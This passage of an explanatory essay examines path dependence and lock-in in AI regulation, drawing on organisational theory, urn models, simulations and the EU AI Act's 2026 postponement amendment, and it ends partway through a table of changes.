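# Lock-in and rigidity in AI governance: can reform reopen policy options?

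## What lock-in means for rules, and what counts as undoing it

Path dependence is a process in which early choices set off self-reinforcing feedback that narrows later choices. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why an inferior technology can stay in use for decades. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David wrote about in 1985. Typists worldwide still use it, although engineers have since designed layouts that David considered more efficient. Brian Arthur modelled the idea mathematically, using coloured balls in an urn, and political scientists and management scholars later applied it to laws, agencies and firms.

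AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agency practices and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Path dependence matters there because governments are choosing rules for a technology that changes much faster than statutes do. When a legislature picks one way of regulating, companies, inspectors and courts adjust to it. Some years later, alternatives that were open at the start may have become impractical. Lock-in is the late stage of this process, in which people keep reproducing one pattern even when they know a better one. It is a matter of degree, and any claim that it has occurred in a given case is only a hypothesis. Rigidity is the general term for difficulty of change, whatever the cause. It includes cases that don't involve this kind of feedback, such as a rule that is hard to change because someone holds a veto right.

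### From open choice to lock-in

In *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), the management scholars Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch try to make path dependence testable. They argue that if the term means only that history matters, every decision is path dependent and the term explains nothing. They describe path dependence as a process with three phases.

In the preformation phase, people have many options, though existing habits and institutions limit them, and nobody can predict where a given decision will lead. The phase ends at a critical juncture, when a decision triggers self-reinforcing feedback, meaning that each use of a rule makes it more attractive to use again or harder to replace. In the formation phase that follows, one pattern gains ground and becomes harder to reverse, but other choices remain possible. By the lock-in phase, the pattern is fixed. Newcomers have to adopt it too,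 and everyone keeps following it even when more efficient alternatives are available.

Technological lock-in can be nearly complete. Koch observes in *Strategic path dependence* that this makes it easy to measure, because one can compare the single product left on the market with those that competed at the outset. Social patterns don't leave a single product to compare. Sydow and colleagues therefore picture lock-in within organisations as a corridor, where the core pattern stays fixed and daily practice varies around it. Regulation is much more like this than like technological lock-in. Two inspectors can apply the same statute differently for years without changing the core pattern, and anyone who simply counts amendments may mistake variation within that pattern for a change to it.

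Early models also treated the triggering event as small and random, which would fit legislation badly. Sydow and colleagues drop that requirement. They note that the VHS video format beat a technically superior rival after its maker, Matsushita, secured content from the major Hollywood studios, a deal that was neither small nor accidental. They do require the eventual rigidity to be an unintended consequence, so a legislature that entrenches a rule on purpose, and gets the entrenchment it wanted, is not a case of path dependence.

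Four mechanisms can produce the feedback. Coordination effects arise when people share a rule. The more people follow it, the better each can anticipate the others and the easier it becomes for them to deal with one another. If five countries accept the same format for safety reports on AI models, a sixth gains more by accepting it than the first one did. Complementarity effects arise when practices work better together than separately, so departing from the set becomes harder. For example, a law's list of high-risk AI uses becomes harder to change once insurers, public buyers and standards bodies have based their own documents on it.

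Learning effects are the gains in speed and reliability that come with repetition and would be lost in a switch. An agency whose staff have spent ten years reviewing paperwork will handle the next file well but would be a beginner at testing the software itself. Finally, adaptive expectations depend on guesses about what others will do. Companies that expect a draft standard to prevail build to it early, and their investment then becomes a reason to adopt it.

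This list leaves out power, and the omission is contested. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, counts political authority as a source of feedback in its own right, because those who hold it can rewrite the rules to gain more of it. Sydow and colleagues disagree, arguing that a power relation is unequal from the beginning, whereas a path starts from an open situation. The disagreement matters for AI rules because lobbying is the obvious alternative to lock-in as an explanation whenever a bad rule survives. One workable way to tell them apart is to ask where the lobby got its strength. If the rule itself enriched the firms that now defend it, there is a feedback loop, but if they were just as strong before the rule existed, ordinary influence is enough to explain its survival.

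### Why politics is slow to correct itself

Markets can leave a bad path when competitors with a better product take customers away, or when investors back an option that loses money now but pays off later. Pierson argues that politics has only weak versions of both mechanisms. An agency that performs badly rarely faces a rival that can take away the people it serves and bankrupt it. Learning from mistakes is also harder in politics, because there is no common measure like price, goals are many and disputed, and long causal chains separate decisions from their results. Even people who agree that something has gone wrong may not agree on which part of the system to blame.

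Politicians' short time horizons make this worse. Pierson recalls that in 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Whoever switches to a better rule faces the difficulties at once, while the benefits arrive under a successor. Political institutions also favour the status quo by design, partly because lawmakers want to bind the rivals who may replace them and partly because people will only invest under rules they expect to last. Pierson's examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. On their own, such requirements create rigidity without feedback, but they matter for path dependence because they make it harder to leave a path that feedback has already formed.

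Pierson argues from the general character of politics and gives illustrations, but does not measure how often governments get stuck. He also concedes that a government can order everyone to change at once, which no market can do. Britain did this when it shifted to metric units, but switching costs there were fairly low, and the main problem was getting people to change at the same time.

Regulators who act early face a different difficulty. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it; by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In Collingridge's example, a government could easily have changed the design and use of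 the motor car in 1908, but could not have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this knowledge is missing early on because effects become evident only once people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built social and economic life around it. That same adoption makes the technology harder to control.

For legislatures, the dilemma is that waiting lets the technology become entrenched, while acting early may entrench a rule based on poor guesses. Collingridge's 1980 book offers several strategies for keeping control. Genus and Stirling list keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making performance less sensitive to error among them. They add that many readers reduce Collingridge's advice to corrigibility, the preference for decisions that can later be corrected, and overlook his advice to maintain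 several technical options to avoid depending on one. The regulatory counterpart is diversity of policy options, which means the number of different approaches a government could in practice adopt and how evenly governments use them.

A system's corrective capacity is its ability to notice that a rule is failing, decide on a change and carry it out. Pierson's account suggests trouble with all three steps, and Collingridge's suggests trouble with noticing the failure and carrying out the change.

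### How anyone locked in could get out

If lock-in means that the people in a regulatory system have lost the power to choose among alternatives, it is inconsistent to expect those same people to choose their way out. Sydow and colleagues raise this paradox against their own theory. Their answer is to examine the path from a standpoint outside it. Those who run the routine have to stop long enough to observe it and work out which feedback keeps it going. A regulator might get this outside view from a court, an audit office, a parliamentary inquiry or a foreign agency that does the job differently.

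This only partly resolves the paradox, because it works only if lock-in is less than total, and so depends heavily on the corridor. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, are also more cautious about what an outside view achieves. It may create an opening, but people can respond to an opening, or to a shock, by clinging harder to what they know.

How to undo lock-in depends on the mechanism behind it. If coordination holds the pattern in place, a credible public commitment may be enough, because people will move if they are confident that others will too. Lock-in from learning effects is harder to undo, because skill acquired under one rule does not transfer readily to another. The new rule then needs a subsidy, possibly an expensive one, until it catches up. A reform that repeals the old rule without funding training would leave this kind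 of lock-in largely unchanged.

The 2009 article treated the interruption of feedback as the central issue, but the 2020 article argues that the original feedback has largely stopped in the lock-in phase, and that the pattern stays stable because other practices have grown around it. It cites a study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extra-long working hours, where recruitment, project pricing and even the timing of internal meetings had come to depend on the long day. Reformers in that position also have to change the surrounding practices. For a law, these would be the contracts, forms, job descriptions and software built around it.

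Sydow and colleagues consider several definitions of breaking a path, including destroying the old pattern, returning to the open situation of the first phase, and actually switching to something better. They conclude that, at minimum, reform must restore choice by adding at least one superior alternative, because an inferior one gives nobody a real choice. In 2020 they restate the condition as at least one "viable" alternative. A test for rules needs both criteria, because a scheme that is superior on paper may have no inspectors, and a workable scheme may be no better than the one it replaces. Restored choice therefore means that at least one superior and usable alternative exists that was not available before.

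Repealing a law is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test. A government still fails if the replacement is the only thing anyone can now do, and it can pass with the old law in place if a better approach has become something it could really adopt. One weakness of the test is that it needs a standard for judging what is "superior". Sydow and colleagues acknowledge that any charge of inefficiency depends on a base of reference, which the person making the charge has to disclose. For example, a change that saves developers money may be worse for the people whose loan applications an AI system screens.

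Any attempted reform raises three questions. The first is what reinforced the rule. Sydow and colleagues say that without an identifiable mechanism, one has to reject the claim of path dependence, however stubborn the rule. Deliberate choice, lobbying and ordinary delay can also produce a rule that nobody manages to change. The second question is what the reform changed, which could be the rule's dates, scope or duties, or the feedback that reinforces it. Postponing a deadline can leave every feedback loop intact, and may even give companies more time to build around the rule. The third is whether a usable alternative exists after the reform that did not exist before.

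Some evidence suggests that alternatives are easier to find where variety already exists. The 2020 article reports a study by Jing and Benner of Chinese military manufacturers in two regions. Firms in the region with more varied institutions found it much easier to convert to civilian production. This supports the case for diversity of policy options but doesn't settle it, because the two regions differ in many other ways and converting a factory is different from changing a law.

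### Change without a break

Many political scientists think this picture of long stability and rare escape is exaggerated. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen point to work suggesting that lock-in is rare and that institutions normally change gradually. Their opening case is the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Instead, governments of different parties reduced its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary members. The aristocratic chamber became a defender of civil liberties without an outright break with the past.

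This literature builds on a 2005 inventory by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen and distinguishes four forms of gradual change. In displacement, lawmakers replace one rule with another. In layering, they add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them, as with the life peers. In conversion, the text stays the same, but the people who apply it use it for a new purpose. In policy drift, the text also stays the same, but the rule's effect changes because the world has changed. For example, a legal threshold based on the computing power used to train an AI model will drift as developers learn to get more capability out of the same computation.

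The form of a change is a poor guide to whether it restores choice. Layering can give a government a second, better instrument to shift towards, or it can add another document to the cluster that makes the old rule hard to abandon. Conversion may open an alternative without a parliamentary vote. Drift is hard to detect by reading statutes, because a rule can lose its usefulness while its wording stays the same, leaving reformers no change in the text to point to.

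Mahoney and Thelen also explain stability differently. They argue that rules distribute resources, so the winners have to keep mobilising support for them and keep winning arguments about what ambiguous provisions mean. On this view, a rule may look locked in only because its defenders have not lost yet. The difference is observable in principle, because a contested rule should change quickly once its defenders stop this work, whereas a rule held in place by coordination or learning should persist.

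### Objections to the theory

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the sharpest attack on path dependence in 1995. As Pierson reports it, they argue that path dependence matters only where it is remediable, meaning that a feasible improvement exists or existed. If people did the best they could with what they knew, they argue, it makes no sense to call the result inefficient. They expect remediable cases to be rare, because anyone who sees a better option can profit by moving others onto it, and patents and capital markets reward those who wait for that profit.

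Pierson's answer to the second half is strong. Nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better licensing regime, and the markets that are supposed to correct mistakes depend on institutions of this kind. On the first half, Pierson concedes that remediability is probably the right standard for policy, though not for explaining how societies came to be as they are. The concession matters here because asking whether choice has been restored is itself a test of remedy. Anyone who claims that an AI rule is locked in therefore needs to identify a better rule that somebody could adopt. Sydow and colleagues spend one sentence on Liebowitz and Margolis in 2020, dismissing their critique without argument as an "economistic" attempt to make path dependence marginal. Yet they also write in that article that path dependence is "more the exception than the rule", so the two camps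 are closer than the tone suggests.

Another complaint is that scholars use the term "path dependence" too loosely. Adrian Kay made this complaint about policy studies in 2005, and Koch cites him in connection with the debate over whether a concept from economic history applies to organisations at all. The complaint is justified. Pierson calls path dependence a victim of "concept stretching", and in 2009 Sydow and colleagues found more than eighty papers that referred to it in three leading management journals between 1995 and 2008, and judged that the field usually used it as a metaphor. Their 2020 article does not discuss public policy, but it responds to loose usage in general by requiring that a path involve self-reinforcement, so mere repetition is not enough. This rule is usable, but it leaves open what unit it applies to, because their theory concerns single organisations and a regulatory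 system contains dozens. They accept that several paths can coexist in a decentralised system, so anyone claiming that AI regulation is locked in has to specify whether they mean a statute, an agency's routine or the habits of a whole industry.

Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, object to the idea of lock-in. They argue that what observers call lock-in is a provisional stabilisation, and that whether it counts as permanent depends on how long one watches. Even QWERTY may give way to voice recognition. They also argue that firms start and steer feedback rather than simply being subject to it, as Sun Microsystems tried to do when it promoted Java. The line between inside and outside is not fixed in advance either, since an organisation can invite outsiders in.

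In reply, Sydow and colleagues insist that people act in every phase. A lock-in would fade if nobody reproduced it, and no path lasts forever. But they maintain that insiders can usually manage only variations on the path, and that leaving it tends to take a shock or an outsider with resources. The two sides largely agree that lock-in is temporary, and for regulation the issue is mostly how long it lasts. A rule that lasts fifteen years is temporary, but everyone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit during that time still lives under it. The point about steering is harder to set aside. If companies can start feedback deliberately, by building to a standard early and urging others to follow, then some paths in AI governance that look unintended will turn out to have been planned.

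## A numerical model of feedback and late reform

Brian Arthur's urn model lets us calculate how much a reform achieves at different stages of path dependence. It is far too simple to forecast what a legislature will do, but it separates giving people another option from weakening the feedback that steers them away from it, which reformers can easily confuse.

### The same push, early and late

The model represents adoptions of two regulatory approaches, A and B, as balls of two colours in an urn. Each ball stands for one adoption, for instance by a state or an agency. Each step draws a ball at random, then returns it with another ball of the same colour. The colour drawn is the next adopter's choice. The chance that the next adopter picks B therefore equals B's current share of the balls, and each adoption of B makes further adoptions of B more likely.

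Suppose the urn holds eight A balls and two B balls, so B's share is 20%. A reformer who persuades five more adopters to take B raises its share to 7 balls out of 15, or 47%. Now suppose the urn holds 800 A balls and 200 B balls. B's share is again 20%, but the same five adoptions raise it only to 205 out of 1,005, or 20.4%. The late reformer has much less effect because there are a hundred times as many earlier choices to outweigh.

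Luck also matters most at the beginning. Obschonka (2014), in *Integrating Unlocking of Organizational Paths into an Agent-Based Simulation Model*, ran the urn six times for a hundred draws each, and the mix settled after about fifty draws. But this basic version, the Pólya urn, does not produce lock-in. A rule with 20% of the urn gets 20% of new adoptions on average, so it tends to keep its share and both colours survive.

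Lock-in needs stronger feedback. In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) studied urns in which the chance of adding a ball of a given colour is a non-linear function of that colour's current share. Such systems typically have several possible end states, and early random fluctuations determine which one results. In a simple function of this kind, the chance that the next adopter picks B is b²/(b² + (1 − b)²), where b is B's share.

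Squaring the shares increases the leader's advantage. When A has four times as many adoptions as B, the next adopter is four times as likely to pick A as B in the basic urn, and sixteen times as likely in the squared version. B has 20% of the urn but attracts only about 6% of new adoptions, so its share shrinks, which lowers its chances further. Coordination, learning and the other mechanisms behind path dependence could all have this effect on a rule that has fallen behind.

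### Three reforms from the same starting point

In the large urn with strong feedback, B starts at 20%. A reform might pay agencies to adopt B until its share reaches 40%, which takes 333 extra adoptions. The next adopter then has only a 31% chance of picking B. This is below B's 40% share, so the share tends to fall again. If every draw followed the average, B would be back at 20% once total adoptions reached four and a half times their number when the payments ended. Anyone who assessed the reform soon after the payments ended would see that B's share had doubled and might call the reform a success.

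A more generous programme could raise B to 55%, which would take 778 extra adoptions. The next adopter would then pick B 60% of the time, so B would keep growing without further help. On the average path, B reaches 80% when the total has grown about ninefold. This leaves A with the 20% share that B started from, so one lock-in has replaced another. Because the tipping point is exactly half, no single push can produce a lasting mixture. A recovers if the push falls short of that point, and B takes over if it goes past.

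The remaining reform cuts the exponent in the formula from 2 to 1/2 instead of adding B balls, so people respond much less to what earlier adopters chose. With A four times as common as B, the next adopter is now only twice as likely to pick A, which gives B a 33% chance. Because this is more than B's 20% share, B's share grows, though more slowly as the mix approaches half and half. The mix also moves towards half and half if B starts ahead. Cutting the exponent only to 1 would bring back the basic urn, which would stop B's decline but give its share no tendency to recover.

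Delay also makes this kind of reform slower to take effect. On the average path, B reaches 40% after about 9,900 adoptions in the urn of 1,000, compared with about 99 in the urn of ten. Weakening the feedback late therefore moves the system in the right direction, but the mixture may stay close to the old one for a long time.

In this model, changing the feedback sustains diversity, but adding an option alone does not. A government could also hold B at 40% by sponsoring about 15 extra adoptions for every 100 ordinary ones, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the feedback stayed strong.

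In regulation, the exponent corresponds to how much someone gains by making the same choice as everyone else. Suppose each regulator accepts safety reports only in the format that most companies already use. A developer that prefers another format has a strong reason to give it up. If regulators agree to accept either format, much of that reason disappears, even without a subsidy for the less common one. Publishing a second format without such an agreement would be more like adding a few B balls to a full urn.

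The urn model leaves out most of politics. Its adopters do not plan ahead, whereas real companies may back a rule because they expect it to win. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that even rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. The model also omits scandals, court rulings, and legislatures that can order every adopter to switch at once.

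The model also treats A and B as equally good. It can show whether the two rules coexist, but not whether a reform has restored choice, because restoring choice requires an alternative that is superior and usable. If A is a bad rule, a reform that eliminates it may be worthwhile even though diversity falls.

### Simulations of breaking out

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models adopters' reasons for choosing between two technologies, A and B. People arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and everyone also gets a bonus for each earlier adopter of the technology they pick. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the bonus per adopter. If the preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds half a point, they will choose A once it is more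 than 20 adopters ahead.

From then on both groups choose A, and each new adoption increases the subsidy B would need to compete. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep two such options in balance is on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy will not bring back the excluded option and a large one will drive out the option that was winning. The urn model produces the same result at 40% and 55%, which is some evidence that it does not depend on the squared formula. Arthur also describes a milder case in which the gains from wider adoption eventually run out and the two technologies can share the market, so some feedback may weaken without reform.

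*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) examines what it takes to undo lock-in in Arthur's model. In the simulations it reports, lock-in survives even when the strength of the network effect, the bonus from earlier adopters, changes by orders of magnitude. Forcing a break-out usually led to rapid lock-in to the rival technology. The market sometimes returned to balance, but only if it was large enough.

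Removing the network effect worked much better. In one set of runs, the modellers set it to zero for people who naturally preferred B whenever A held more than two-thirds of the market. Those people then chose B again, and the market always returned to a competitive balance. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff suggest that making Microsoft publish its source code so that other firms' products can connect to Windows, or having governments inform buyers about Linux, might have a similar effect. Neither measure would cut the network effect to zero, so the simulation shows the most that such a policy could achieve. They also advise governments that want to keep two rivals in the market to step in early, for instance by buying the technology that seems to be losing.

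These adopters choose once and never learn. Obschonka's main simulation is closer to the inside of a regulatory agency, and it includes a shock. It models an organisation of 100 members, each with 75 beliefs about the outside world that may be right, wrong or missing. Members learn from neighbours who know at least as much as they do, but a "similarity" setting controls how reluctant they are to learn from people unlike themselves. Everyone ends up with the same beliefs when this setting is zero, but the organisation splits into many groups that disagree when it is 0.25.

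The organisation locks in when learning no longer changes any member's beliefs. Halfway through each run, Obschonka replaced the outside world with a new, random one, so much of what the members believed became false. A run counted as "unlocked" if the average knowledge score then rose above 0.1, on a scale where 1 means everyone is right about everything. The table gives the share of 300 runs that unlocked.

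| What followed the shock | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.20 | Similarity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate action | 17% | 53% | 33% |
| Replacing 10% of members with outsiders | 100% | 79% | 45% |
| Moving 90% of members to new positions | 22% | 72% | 80% |
| Replacing the whole of an influential top team | 95% | 93% | 99% |

The first row shows that some disagreement helps an organisation recover, but too much hinders it. When all members think alike, they have no spare ideas, and the 17% of runs that recover are those in which the new world happened to resemble the old one. Bringing in outsiders works best in such a uniform organisation. In a divided organisation, some members often already have the useful knowledge, and moving people around helps more than hiring. An agency whose inspectors all trained on the same paperwork would presumably need recruits from elsewhere, while one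 with a neglected technical unit might do better by reassigning its staff.

Replacing an influential top team appears to work at every setting, but it does so by making members think alike. At the 0.25 setting, it raised average knowledge to 0.73, compared with 0.19 for moving people around, but it left almost everyone with the same beliefs, while moving people preserved most of the diversity. The new leaders replaced one pattern with another, much as the subsidy that raised B to 55% did, and the organisation would face the next shock with little diversity of belief.

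These percentages are easy to overrate, because 0.1 is a low threshold when the most uniform organisations averaged 0.95 before the shock, and because no run measures a real institution. Obschonka calls for laboratory experiments to check the results. The simulation also assumes that escape requires an outside shock, following the definition of lock-in it adopts, so it is not evidence that real organisations need one.

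### When regulation is a race

Political strategy is the largest gap in these models. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) describes AI regulation as a race between policymakers who are learning what to regulate and an industry that is gaining the power to stop them. The argument has no equations, but its assumptions are clear enough to examine one by one.

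Callander assumes that society mostly learns about AI's harms by using AI, so policymakers learn faster when the industry grows faster. Growth also gives the industry political power, which it will use to shape the rules in its own favour. Policymakers therefore gradually lose control over policy while they are still learning which policy to choose. Regulating before the industry grows would solve the political problem, but at that stage nobody knows which regulation is right. This is Collingridge's dilemma with a different cause, because here policymakers lose control when the industry becomes able to block them.

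According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, not directly on its market size. The number of votes depends on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has and where its voters live under the electoral system. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, whose biggest firms' market valuations enabled it to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

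Politics can also lock in the technology itself. The first companies in the market are the first to gain political influence, and if a rival with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Later entrants can foresee this, which gives them a reason to copy the established approach and leave others unexplored. Lock-in that comes from learning brings some improvement, but Callander considers this political kind purely wasteful.

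Callander proposes two remedies. One is to shield regulation from the industry's political power by giving authority to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes strong. Callander asks how finance would look today if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. The other is to influence the form market power takes, for example by keeping the firms with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. The AI industry could still grow, but its parts would compete in politics as well as in the market, and their rival lobbying might give policymakers better information.

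Founding an agency early is like adding balls to an urn that still holds few, while separating money from votes is meant to weaken the feedback. But Callander accepts that the industry might capture an agency, and breaking up an industry's functions would require political power that, on this argument, policymakers are losing.

Whether this process is path dependence or ordinary lobbying depends on how much of the industry's growth comes from permissive rules. Callander does not measure that, so the chapter describes a possible mechanism but does not show that it operates. Callander also says little about how opposition develops. Visible harms could lead voters to organise against the industry while it grows, which would slow the loss of control.

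### Good paperwork, little protection

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the narrower problem of why AI companies may produce all the required documents while doing too little to prevent harm. Here "lock-in" means a customer's cost of changing supplier, not a government's difficulty in changing a rule, so "switching cost" is the safer term.

The model has a vendor that sells an AI system, an organisation that deploys it, and a regulator that can punish harm only when there is evidence. The vendor moves first and chooses how open the system will be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. Buyers will adopt the system only if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence, which is useful to the deployer only if the deployer can credibly demand compensation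 or leave. Burnat and Davidson divide the deployer's power to do either by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost.

Once the vendor has met the minimum for auditability, any further openness costs money and makes punishment more likely, so it stops there. Its spending on reducing harm follows from the penalties it expects:

harm reduction = (penalty ÷ cost of reducing harm) × (exposure through ordinary evidence + exposure through independent audits)

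High switching costs lower the first kind of exposure. A deployer that cannot switch vendors has less reason to monitor the system, so less evidence is produced and the vendor has less reason to make the system safe. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

In the model's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audits, the vendor's efforts lower it to 37%. Cutting the switching cost to 1 makes monitoring more worthwhile and lowers the probability to 27%. Adding strong independent audits at this lower switching cost reduces it to zero.

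By the paper's mathematics, audits account for most of the benefit of combining the two reforms in the last result. In this example, independent audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm whatever the switching cost, and the combined reform sets it to 1. Lowering the switching cost helps when audits are weak but is unnecessary when they are strong. This follows partly from the model's definition of an audit as exposure that the vendor cannot control. Burnat and Davidson warn that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little, and that real audits can become another form of proxy compliance.

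In the model, mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm also increase the vendor's effort, because both add exposure that does not depend on the deployer's monitoring. Raising the minimum for auditability also helps, so documentation rules have some value. The numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit them to any industry.

The model is also static. It has one vendor and a switching cost set from outside the model, so it contains no self-reinforcing feedback and cannot show a rule becoming locked in. It can, however, explain a form of policy drift. If deployers build more of their work around one vendor's system, switching costs rise, monitoring falls and harm becomes more likely, while the vendor still supplies the documents the rule requires. A regulator that checked only those documents would not see that the rule was protecting people less than before.

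## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, relies heavily on the kinds of documents and audits that Burnat and Davidson modelled. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties due to start later, in stages. In July 2026, six days before many of the main duties were due to start, the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, so it is evidence both for and against the idea that the Act has become hard to change.

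### A product-safety law for software

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the amended law. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only if the systems meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places almost no requirements on systems in the lowest level.

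An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and covers stand-alone software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Annex I lists the EU's product-safety laws. A system is high-risk under this annex if one of those laws requires an outside body to check a product, such as a surgical robot, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

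Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the engineering details to standards bodies, as EU law has long done for machinery and medical devices.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for drafting the standards for AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that if the EU publishes one of these standards in its Official Journal, the standard carries a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then prove that their systems comply with the Act's general wording.

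Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements. Providers do this themselves for most of the uses in Annex III. Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority. AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment required by that product's own law, so the maker of a surgical robot deals with the AI requirements and the medical-device rules together. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate a system and order its withdrawal.

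### What could entrench the template

Standards are the most likely source of coordination effects. If most makers of hiring software build to one standard, auditors learn to check it and customers learn to ask for it. A maker that demonstrates fairness in a different way then has to convince auditors and customers who have never seen its method. Compliance spending adds learning effects. A firm that has trained staff and bought record-keeping software for the Act has a reason to defend the rules, even if it opposed them at first.

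The Act also creates many new public bodies. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article from about September 2025, lists an AI Office in the Commission, a board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Each of the 27 member states needs at least one market surveillance authority and an authority to supervise notified bodies. As staff in these bodies gain experience, they will add to the learning effects. Links to other EU law add complementarity effects, because changing the AI requirements for medical devices also affects how notified bodies test those devices.

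The article argues that politics has locked the Act in, because legislators and officials who fought over every detail would have to admit they were wrong in order to dismantle it. It adds that Commission officials build careers by passing laws, because the EU has little money to spend. Both claims are plausible, but they describe causes of rigidity, not self-reinforcing feedback. Pride and career incentives would protect the law even if nobody had ever used it, and they don't grow with each use.

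A more basic difficulty is that the high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, and the first harmonised AI standard appeared only in October 2026. Before then, feedback could come only from companies preparing for rules they expected. The product-safety template is decades older than the Act, and Europe already had testing bodies and legal habits built around it when the Commission began drafting rules for AI. If there is path dependence here, it probably lies in EU product regulation as a whole, and the AI Act is a late example. Establishing even that would require evidence about why the drafters chose the template, since they may have thought it was the best one available.

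### How late standards forced the issue

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies faced a deadline without the specifications they had expected to build to.

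Political pressure also grew. Silicon Continent quotes a September 2025 speech in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. That month, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, told a Swiss newspaper that closing specific legal gaps would have been better than "betting on one big throw".

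A delay was still uncertain in November 2025. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft amendment contained no pause for the AI rules. The European Commission's formal proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), followed nine days later and did contain one. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that companies had the means to comply. The proposal also set latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which would apply even without that confirmation.

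Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the condition and made the latest dates fixed. Under the Commission's version, companies could have gained from slower work on standards, which would have put off their duties until the latest dates at most. Some of the experts who write the standards work for those companies. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay, as long as people believe the dates will hold.

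Negotiators had expected to finish in late April 2026, but they disagreed about Annex I and its link to product-safety law (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May, less than six months after the proposal (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

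In the amendment's preamble, the legislators attribute the delay to both late standards and the late setup of national authorities. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts more weight on the authorities. Standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have applied without them, whereas a member state cannot enforce the Act without an enforcement body. Caroli is right about the law, but in practice standards were the most predictable way to comply. The Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical specifications as a substitute, but these were late too. The EU had come to depend on one route to compliance, which Collingridge advised against.

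Ordinary delay made a postponement hard to refuse, and lobbying added to the pressure, so lock-in isn't needed to explain these events. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes describes how big technology companies lobbied for more time and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI.

### What changed and what stayed

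The table sorts the main changes by whether they altered the Act's dates, its scope, its duties or the feedback that could reinforce it.

| Subject | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | Duties start 2 August 2026 | Duties start 2 December 2027 | Date |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Duties start 2 August 2027 | Duties start 2 August 2028 | Date |
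| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | Duty starts 2 August 2026 | Providers have until 2 December 2026 | Date |
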